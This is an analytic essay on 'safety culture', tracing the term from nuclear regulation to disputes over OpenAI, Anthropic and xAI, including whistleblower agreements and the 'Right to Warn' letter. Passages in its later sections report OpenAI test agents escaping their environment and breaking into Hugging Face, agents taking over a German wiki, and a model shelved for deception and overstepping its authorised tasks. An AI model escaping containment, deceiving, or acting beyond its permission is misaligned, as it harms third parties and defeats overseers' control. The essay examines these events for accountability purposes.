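# "Safety culture" as a charge in public disputes over frontier AI labs

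## What "safety culture" means and how it can be assessed

Safety culture is the set of shared attitudes and working habits that lead an organisation to give safety the attention it warrants. The term comes from the nuclear industry, where international advisers adopted it after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. It later spread to oil refining, railways, shipping and hospitals. Since 2024, critics have used the term against frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these critics used to work at the companies.

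### Origin

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on an international review of that year's reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. In 1988 the group made safety culture a basic principle of plant management, but it left the meaning open and gave no guidance on how to assess it. The group tried to address both gaps in *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), usually known by its series number, INSAG-4.

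The phrase had already appeared in the press in December 1984, according to the sociologist Silbey's *Taming Prometheus* (2009). Days after the disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, a spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident, and inspectors found hundreds of longstanding violations there. So one of the first public uses of the term was to assign blame that turned out to be misplaced.

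### The definition and its three levels

INSAG defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that, as an "overriding priority", nuclear plant safety issues "receive the attention warranted by ...". Any company will favour safety when it conflicts with no other aim, so an observer can tell whether safety is the overriding priority only when there is a conflict. INSAG named two sources of conflict, the demands of production and of project schedules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, also compared safety with other aims in its definition. Its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) refers to a commitment shared by leaders and individuals "to emphasize safety over competing goals".

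The word "significance" is harder to apply. Attention has to match an issue's significance, so somebody must first decide how serious the issue is. Silbey quotes Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants and called that decision "the crux of the quandary". The decision is even harder in AI, where experts disagree about how likely the gravest harms are, so two people can agree on everything a company did and still disagree about its safety culture.

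INSAG-4 sets out requirements at three levels. At the policy level, senior management must state that safety comes first, ahead of production if necessary, and employ enough experienced people to do the work without "undue haste or pressure". It must also have competent people outside the normal chain of command review the company's practices regularly. In a large organisation, an independent internal unit must monitor safety and report to senior management.

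Managers turn policy into routine practice. They put each person's responsibilities in writing, with enough detail to leave no gaps or overlaps, and they do not tie bonuses to output alone. They discipline gross negligence, but never in a way that encourages people to hide mistakes. They also audit working practices with help from outside experts.

INSAG asked individual staff for a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. An operator facing an unfamiliar task should ask what could go wrong and what the consequences would be. If something unexpected happens, the operator should stop to think, seek help if necessary and avoid shortcuts. Afterwards, the operator should record the result, even if it was routine, so that others can use it.

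INSAG expected the industry to respond, "But this is what we do already". It answered that attitudes are intangible but have tangible signs, and it listed questions about those signs in an appendix. The questions include whether anyone can name a case in which a person's attitude to safety decided a promotion, whether managers use a safety-related delay in a plant's start-up to show staff that safety comes first, and how the senior safety manager's standing compares with that of other department heads. For research organisations, the closest nuclear counterpart to AI labs, INSAG asked whether staff can report new findings that may invalidate an earlier safety analysis, and where they can appeal if the first report has no effect. It intended the questions for self-examination and warned against treating them as a yes/no checklist. That warning is also relevant to the outside ratings that now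 score AI companies' culture.

### How nuclear bodies assess it

The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) sets out a procedure for assessing safety culture. A plant assembles a team, typically of eight to twelve people, from all levels and functions, with at least one specialist in safety culture. The team uses several methods and analyses the results of each separately. It describes its findings before comparing them with any standard, because assessors who start from how things should be tend to bias what they record.

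Anonymous questionnaires reach the most people and let the team compare departments and ranks. If managers think reporting works and technicians do not, that gap is a finding. But the figures can look more precise than they are, and the IAEA cautions that a response rate below 70 percent weakens them further. Interviews give more detail but are not anonymous, and staff may be guarded if they think the interviewer represents management. Focus groups let the team see the effects of rank and peer pressure, but these also shape the answers. Observation shows what people do, although people behave differently when watched. Document review lets the team compare what an organisation intends with what it does. According to the guidance, documents written mainly to satisfy outside stakeholders may not reflect how the organisation thinks, a caution that matters for AI.

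Most ways of assessing safety culture require access to the company. Outsiders can read only the documents that the company publishes or somebody leaks. Unless management agrees, they cannot survey a representative sample of staff, sit in on a meeting about whether to delay a release, or compare what managers and engineers believe.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has access to the companies it regulates, but it still declined to measure attitudes. Its policy statement lists nine traits of a positive safety culture, including leaders who show commitment to safety in their decisions, prompt correction of problems, and a workplace where people raise concerns without fear of retaliation. But the NRC cannot enforce the statement and did not develop the traits for use in inspections. It wrote that it "will not monitor or trend values" and left that to the companies. Instead, it monitors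 their performance and treats poor performance as a possible sign of a cultural problem. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, Lochbaum (2014) criticised the agency for praising safety culture without requiring it. This is a fair criticism of the statement, but less fair to the agency as a whole, because its oversight programme for reactors already included thirteen safety culture components.

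The evidence on whether survey scores track actual safety is mixed. Strauch, an accident specialist at the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviewed it in *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (2015). The most encouraging result comes from American nuclear plants, where Morrow and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with measures such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and inspection findings. They found a moderate relationship between higher scores and fewer problems. Antonsen's study of an offshore drilling platform was less encouraging. He had questionnaires from before and after an accident there, and he interviewed more than 150 workers. The earlier survey did not reveal the problems that the investigation exposed, because it relied on the answers of workers who believed that they followed procedures and reported incidents far more than they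 did.

An accurate safety measure can also mislead an organisation if it tracks the wrong thing. In March 2005 an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Silbey recounts that BP had judged its safety largely by personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls. Because that injury figure was improving, the company believed its design and management risks were under control too. An independent panel found that safety programmes lacked resources and that the company relied on routine overtime instead of hiring. An AI company that tracked only how often its chatbot gives offensive answers could make the same mistake.

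### The circularity objection

Le Coze (2019) observes in *How safety culture can make us think* that the term has remained contentious for almost three decades. Silbey's review criticizes the concept itself as well as the questionnaires. She argued that people invoke culture as both the explanation of technological disasters and the remedy for them. After an accident, investigators conclude that the company had a poor safety culture, and their main evidence is the accident itself. Since safety consists largely in things not happening, a safety culture becomes "observable only when it ceases to exist". Such an explanation can't be refuted, and a company with the same habits but better luck would not be accused of having a poor safety culture.

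Silbey's other complaint is that the literature promoting safety culture barely mentions conflict, inequality or competing interests. Much of it assumes that managers and workers want the same thing, and in practice attention often falls on the people with the least authority. After the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash killed 35 people in London, the judge who led the inquiry called for better recruitment and training and an end to excessive overtime. Silbey reads this as focusing on the labourers rather than the railway's management, although overtime is surely a management decision too. She also argues that talk of culture makes hazardous technologies seem manageable, and so supports continued investment in them when the alternative might be to do less. On her account, the phrase spread while regulation, trade unions and civil litigation were becoming weaker checks on industry. She calls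 this an affinity and does not claim that one caused the other.

This objection applies less to INSAG-4 than one might expect, because INSAG began with senior management, staffing and incentives. It applies more to the attitude surveys that came later. In the AI disputes, staff usually blame executives, so only the part of the objection about money still applies. Arguing over whether executives care enough about safety can divert attention from what investors, competitors and the law reward them for doing.

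The standard reply to the circularity is to look for specific, observable indicators. Strauch proposed that investigators examine what a company did and decided, ask whether those decisions contributed to the accident, and draw cautious inferences about culture from them, rather than try to assess culture directly. INSAG's questions also allow the indicators to be chosen before anything goes wrong. For example, if junior staff have no way to take a safety concern to the person in charge, that is a fault whether or not an accident follows. The nuclear survey results also help avoid the circularity, because the researchers measured attitudes and plant performance separately.

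Indicators reduce the problem but don't remove it, because someone still has to infer an attitude from a practice. Strauch describes an accident that shows how that inference can fail. A shipping company had exceeded regulatory requirements in several ways, and audits of one of its vessels had consistently found only minor faults. The vessel then struck a highway bridge while its crew was trying to pass under it.

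### Four claims against an AI company

Frontier AI companies, also called labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several have published a safety framework, which is a policy on how the company will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons. A framework typically describes levels of dangerous capability and the precautions the company will take when a model reaches them. In INSAG's scheme, a framework is a policy statement. An assessment would naturally begin with it but should also use other evidence, because the company wrote the framework partly for outsiders.

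When critics say that a frontier AI lab has a poor safety culture, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI in May 2024, they may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Critics may mean that safety gets too few resources. This is the easiest claim to put in numbers, because one can count the people who work on safety and measure their budget and computing power. A company that disputes the charge can publish these figures, but readers still need a standard to judge them by. INSAG's standard was whether staff can do safety work without undue haste. It also asked whether top management reviews the needs of the safety function and what comes of the review.

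Critics may mean that schedules override safety. Budgets are weak evidence of this, because a well-funded team can still get one week for tests that need four. The charge needs evidence of a particular decision, in which someone chose to keep a release date despite an unfinished test or an unanswered warning. To show a problem with culture, critics need a pattern of such decisions, not just one. A delay for safety reasons that costs the company money is good evidence in its favor.

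A third possibility is that staff cannot speak up. Reporting culture is the extent to which staff can raise safety concerns without fear and expect action on them. Having a hotline is not enough to establish it. An assessment should cover whether employees know about the hotline and use it, what happened to the problems they reported, and how the company treated the people who reported them. A contract that forbids criticism of the company would be direct evidence that staff cannot speak freely. Such restrictions also make the other claims harder to prove, because outsiders learn about budgets and deadlines largely from employees. If nobody inside a company complains, outsiders cannot tell whether staff are content or afraid.

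The most serious charge is that leaders do not mean what they say about safety. It concerns tone from the top, the priority that leaders signal through their words and decisions, and it is the hardest to establish because it is partly about motive. A broken promise is some evidence, but a leader may have made it sincerely and dropped it when a competitor moved faster or the risk came to seem smaller. Private messages that contradict public statements would be stronger evidence, as would a long series of conflicts that leaders always settled against safety.

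## What staff and rivals have alleged, and how companies answered

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 made "safety culture" a familiar accusation against AI companies. Leike led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who had announced his own departure a couple of days earlier. OpenAI had formed the team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. On 17 May Leike gave his reasons for leaving in a series of posts on X, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team.

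### Leike's posts

Leike wrote that he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities" for some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wanted much more of the company's effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models. Nobody disputes that he disagreed with his managers, but whether he was right is a matter of judgement and depends on how soon one expects dangerous systems. A colleague who thought them decades away could have considered the existing budget for that work generous.

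His complaint about resources was more concrete. For months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and at times had to fight for computing power, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*. Company records could settle this by showing what the team asked for, what it got and what product teams got over the same months.

Leike then wrote, in a widely quoted sentence, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His claim about processes can be checked, for example by finding out whether a company finished a test before a launch, but his claim about culture is an inference, and he cited no incident or decision to support it.

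Two months later, an anonymous employee gave The Washington Post an example, saying that OpenAI had planned a launch party for GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," the employee said, in a quote reprinted by TechYes. OpenAI had released GPT-4o four days before Leike's posts. The company replied that the launch had been stressful for staff but that it had not cut corners. Dated test results and the date of the launch approval would show which account is closer to the truth.

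### The pledge of computing power

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured on the problem over four years. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune on 21 May 2024 that the team never received anything close to that, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They were anonymous, but they agreed with one another and with what Leike had written under his own name.

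OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had in July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. The Next Web later described the pledge as 20 percent of the company's compute, which would have been a much larger promise. OpenAI never explained how it would spread the compute over the four years. At an even rate, the team was due 5 percent of the 2023 total each year, but if most of it was to come in the fourth year, the team could have received almost nothing by May 2024 without OpenAI breaking the pledge.

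On that reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when Leike left. But it then dissolved the team ten months into a four-year programme and moved the work into its wider research. It could still have kept the promise by giving the computing power to other alignment researchers. Only OpenAI's usage figures would show whether it did, and it could publish them without revealing how its models work.

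### What OpenAI's leaders replied

Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike on the day of the posts that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. The next day Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer reply signed by him and Altman. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and had laid the foundations for releasing capable systems safely. They also wrote that they would accept later release dates if a model took longer to meet their safety bar.

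Neither man gave a figure for the team's computing power, although Leike's most checkable complaint was about how much the team got. Their reply was mostly about intentions. The statement on release dates was more useful, because outsiders could later compare it with what OpenAI did.

Leike joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, before the end of the month to continue the same line of research. He has since had an interest in how OpenAI compares with his employer. But someone who left because he could not get the resources for his work would likely make the same move, so it is weak evidence of his motives either way.

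OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. When its safety head, Johannes Heidecke, left and the company merged safety work with research, chief research officer Mark Chen told employees that the change would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions, The Next Web reported. His argument is reasonable, because a separate team may review a model only after everyone else has decided to release it. But the merger gives up the independence that INSAG-4 calls for in internal safety monitors, because researchers who answer to the people building a model are poorly placed to check it. A list of the launches that safety staff changed or stopped before and after the merger would help show whether Chen was right.

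Altman gave a more personal explanation for the departures in a New Yorker profile, saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He confirmed a real difference in outlook, but a company can have sound procedures even if its chief executive dislikes the style of safety researchers.

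The New Yorker's investigation, published in April 2026, questioned whether Altman had meant his safety promises. Its reporters used memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs Anthropic. According to Tech Brew's summary, the investigation alleged that Altman repeatedly gave low priority to safety commitments he had championed in public. Notes written at the time are better evidence than later recollections, but Amodei was already involved in the dispute when he wrote his.

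OpenAI had promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. Before Microsoft invested in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with keeping that promise at the top, and Altman agreed, according to a passage of the New Yorker article quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*. Amodei then discovered that the deal allowed Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. The contract would show whether that provision was there, but not whether Altman had misled Amodei or had merely given way in a negotiation.

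### Rival researchers on xAI

In July 2025, researchers at two rival labs criticized xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after it released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests and their results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", though he said he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. TechCrunch reported their posts as an attack on xAI's safety culture, although much of the complaint was about missing documents.

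The two researchers' employers stood to gain from the criticism, but anyone could confirm that xAI had not published a system card. It was harder to know whether xAI had done any testing. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results, so outsiders could not check his answer until the company issued a model card in August.

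Other companies' records were worse than the contrast with xAI implied, and Marks conceded that their practices had problems too. In April 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. One late document may mean only that a team was short of staff. To support a charge about xAI's culture, critics would need to show that the company repeatedly released models before documenting them, or that someone inside asked for a delay and was refused.

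### The resignations of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. They had different complaints, though news reports often treated their resignations as a single warning. Neither alleged that an employer had released a dangerous model or skipped a test.

Tech Brew (2026) reported that Sharma, who had led research on safeguards, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". His concerns extended well beyond AI, and he planned to study poetry. He did not name a decision in which people had given in to these pressures, so his letter is weak evidence about Anthropic's culture, but it does show that a company founded by people who left OpenAI over safety faces the same pressures.

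Hitzig, a research scientist, objected to advertising in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's and argued that users had trusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and to keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig predicted that the company would face strong financial pressure to break these promises, but did not accuse it of having done so. An auditor could later test whether advertising influences answers by comparing what ChatGPT says about advertisers' products with what it says about similar products from non-advertisers.

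### OpenAI after its agents attacked another company

The charge against OpenAI became more specific in the summer of 2026. In July, the company was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

In August, WIRED reported that many OpenAI teams had paused other work in response to the incident to improve prevention, detection and incident response, and that the company was deliberately slowing its research, according to a summary by The Decoder. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, called the incident a pivotal moment, and other employees spoke about it with unusual candour. OpenAI had shown that it could put security ahead of research, but only after a public failure. The same decision without such a failure would have been better evidence of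 a good culture.

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees e-mailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time, according to a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The employees said that no extra security measures followed. OpenAI said that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

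This is the most direct public evidence that schedules overrode safety at a frontier AI company. The Times's reporters saw messages that the employees had written before the harm occurred, so hindsight cannot have influenced the warning, and the reported answer mentions the release date. But this is one exchange, and executives at a large company receive many warnings. A log of a year's warnings and what managers did about each would show whether this one was typical. Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, concluded that OpenAI should replace its management, but a single case is weak support for that conclusion.

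### David Robinson's essay

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" by David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the company's safety team. Robinson had spent three and a half years there, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

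Robinson criticized the method that OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, but he did not blame his former colleagues, whom he called smart and hard-working.

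Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, summarised the nuclear lesson as layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. The comparison works well for organisational habits such as independent review and limits on haste, but less well for engineering. Reactor designers can calculate much of what happens when a pump fails, whereas Robinson warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to make systems follow human values. Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that releasing a system in stages is how to find faults nobody can predict. That reply is weaker for the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing, before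 any release.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. It did not dispute Robinson's description of iterative deployment. The two sides disagree about whether the method is careful enough for the models OpenAI now builds, and no internal document alone can settle that. The closest thing to corroboration would be a count of serious failures over time, adjusted for the growing number of agents in use, and an independent judgement of how many of those failures ordinary nuclear or aviation practice would have prevented.

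### The conduct OpenAI can cite

OpenAI's best answer to Robinson is its decision in late September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's safety standards, according to iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had shown more deception in tests and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Holding it back gave competitors time, so the decision probably hurt OpenAI commercially. It also matches what Altman and Brockman wrote in 2024 about accepting later release dates.

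OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The delay was short, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month. Results for GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor on the same tests, against a pass mark fixed in advance, would show whether OpenAI had solved the problem or relaxed the standard.

The company has also disclosed a good deal about its failures. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents. In August it issued a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack, and at its request two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page analysis. OpenAI limited their work to the events of 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported, so the groups could not examine the earlier decisions that matter most to a charge about culture. The company has not always disclosed incidents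 promptly. It confirmed an earlier one, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki site, only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

OpenAI's leaders have also changed their public tone. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in September that the need to build defences against other AI must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison 2026). Altman backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

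OpenAI's safety framework provides a stricter test than speeches. In it, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of any model that reaches the highest level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the July attack, some safety experts argued that OpenAI's models might already have reached that level, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI makes the initial assessment itself. An outside evaluator with access to the models and test results could judge whether the company had applied its definition fairly.

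### How much weight insiders' testimony can bear

Nearly everything outsiders know about these disputes came first from people who worked at the companies. Insiders see which requests managers refuse and which tests they cut short, and specialists like Leike and Robinson can tell a serious omission from a trivial one. Their testimony deserves more weight when they describe something they saw than when they generalise about executives' motives or the culture of departments where they never worked.

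People who leave in protest are also a selected group, because those who think the company is doing well tend to stay and many who leave for ordinary reasons never write about it. The employees who remain are a selected group too, since they have chosen to keep working there, and they may own shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, estimated that nearly half of its staff working on AGI safety had gone by that August. Such a figure is more informative than a list of famous names, although it would be more useful alongside turnover in the rest of the company. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who left but suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was unready for AGI. Several of those who left had worked closely together, so their statements are not fully independent.

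Polite departure statements are no more reliable than angry ones. When Sutskever left OpenAI, he wrote that he trusted the company to build AGI that would be "both safe and beneficial". Months earlier, he had sent board members secret memos questioning Altman's fitness to run it.

Critics' financial interests give readers another reason for suspicion. After Robinson's essay, one commenter proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Disclosure would be useful, but the figures would be hard to interpret. Leavers who still hold shares lose money if their criticism damages the company, so those who have sold are freer to be frank. A job at a competitor is a more obvious conflict of interest, and claims that only the speaker can vouch for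 then need extra checking.

Even honest testimony may describe only a disagreement. Leike wanted more computing power for long-term research, and a manager who refused might have used it to make current products safer. Critics have a stronger case for poor culture if they can show that managers ignored the argument, hid the trade-off or punished the person who raised it. They need to hear from more than the few who choose to speak to show this, but OpenAI's exit agreements gave many former employees a financial reason to keep quiet.

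## The "Right to Warn" letter and whether staff can speak

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which they earn, or "vest", over time. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Those who refused could lose all the equity they had already earned. According to a passage of her article that Willison reproduced, even admitting that the agreement existed breached it.

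Departing employees therefore had to choose between keeping a large sum and being free to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Because the agreements were secret, few outsiders knew that they might explain the silence of people who had left before May 2024.

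Piper's second article drew on leaked documents. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, according to an extract in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. When one man refused to sign and sought a lawyer, OpenAI made a different threat, that it could stop him from selling his equity. Because OpenAI was not publicly traded, employees relied on occasional sales that the company arranged, so he could have kept his shares but been unable to sell them.

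Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But Vox had obtained the founding documents of the company that held the staff's equity. They gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel that equity, and Altman had signed them in April 2023. Gizmodo reported the leak as a sign that he did know. His signature is weaker evidence than Gizmodo suggested, since executives sign long documents that their lawyers prepare. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, made a more damaging admission when he told staff that his team had noticed the provision about a month before the story broke.

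On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a mutual agreement, OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the departing employee. Two months later Kwon told senators that the company had voided the provisions for all current and former employees. The senators' colleagues mentioned no exception when they cited his letter. The two accounts leave it unclear whether people with mutual agreements were released.

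### The letter of 4 June 2024

Twelve days after OpenAI's retreat, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter with 13 signatories. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Some reports also list Anthropic because Nanda had worked there earlier. Six signed anonymously, including all four then at OpenAI, so Nanda was the only current lab employee to sign by name. Three leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

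The signatories argued that AI companies have information the public lacks, such as what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. They said the companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments, no duty to share it with anyone else, and financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervised the companies properly, they wrote, current and former staff were among the few people who could hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements allowed staff to complain only to the companies that might be at fault.

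The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower law did not fill this gap because it mostly protects people who report illegal activity. An engineer who believed in 2024 that a model could help someone make a biological weapon might have had no illegal activity to report. This was the strongest part of their case, and it explains why they asked companies for promises instead of relying on existing law.

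The "Right to Warn" letter proposed four principles. Under one, companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, or punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording is broad enough to cover threats to block share sales as well as threats to cancel shares.

Another principle was that companies should offer staff a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. "Verifiably" implies that staff should be able to check that nobody can identify them, so a hotline that requires them to trust their employer to keep them anonymous would not be enough.

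The signatories also wanted companies to support "a culture of open criticism", in which current and former staff could take concerns about risk to the same three bodies or to the public, provided they protected trade secrets. Of the four requests, this is the closest to what nuclear inspectors mean by safety culture, and it is the hardest to put in a contract. Staff may take years to believe that criticism is safe, even after a company deletes a clause that restricts it.

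The most contentious principle asked companies to promise not to retaliate against people who made confidential information public after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should not release such information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, they argued, staff should remain free to go to the public.

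### Objections to the principles

Companies have an interest in keeping their methods from competitors, and the letter exempts trade secrets from its principle on open criticism. Many warnings need not reveal any, since staff can disclose that a model failed a test without describing how the company trained it. But some warnings are convincing only with technical detail, and for those the letter offers no rule beyond avoiding unnecessary disclosure.

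Security is a harder problem, because an accurate warning can help an attacker. William Saunders, one of the signatories, later told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Publishing the details while the weakness existed would have made a theft more likely. For a flaw like that, a confidential report to a regulator is better than a public one, as long as there is a regulator who can act on it.

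The signatories also left open who decides whether internal channels have failed. Suppose a board considers a researcher's concern and rejects it. The researcher may think the process failed while the board thinks it worked. If the researcher decides, anyone who loses an argument may publish confidential material, but if the company decides, the protection is worthless. Whistleblower statutes usually have a court decide whether the employee's belief was reasonable, and sometimes set a deadline for the company's reply, neither of which a voluntary promise provides.

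OpenAI answered the letter by defending its safety record and agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's new safety committee. It did not commit to the four principles.

### What Congress asked

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's staff agreements required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up federal whistleblower rewards. These allegations were more serious than those about limits on public criticism, because federal rules forbid companies to impede reports to the SEC.

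OpenAI told senators that month that it had opened its anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024, before the Vox articles, and that its employee handbook prohibited retaliation. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent Altman questions, published by Warren's office (2024). They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them and whether the company had penalised anyone who made one. They also asked whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted.

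Saunders told the subcommittee in September that lawmakers who wanted to hear from insiders should give them a clear point of contact and legal protection (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He also said he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own. On that view, better internal channels would not be enough, because staff would still be reporting to people he no longer trusted.

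### What companies and the law now provide

OpenAI has since published a Raising Concerns Policy, which sets out its hotline, its ban on retaliation and employees' right to go to government agencies. Anthropic's arrangements are narrower in one respect. The October 2024 version of its safety framework provides for anonymous reports that the company is breaking the framework, which may not cover risks the framework overlooks. But Anthropic also promised there that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed.

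California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI companies who assess or manage the most serious risks as part of their job when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can act on them. Sayidali and colleagues criticise its high threshold, which requires a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The act also protects reports that a company has violated it, so it is somewhat broader than they suggest. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their directors every quarter.

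Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended it to contractors. Neither had become law by August. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack to illustrate the gap in existing law. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the attack and warned a government body.

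European law comes closest to the letter's principle on confidential information. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, can protect people who go public after the authorities have failed to take appropriate action within a set time, usually three months. It also protects them if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The directive is better than the letter on the question of who decides, but it still depends on a breach of EU law and is of little use to most staff in San Francisco.

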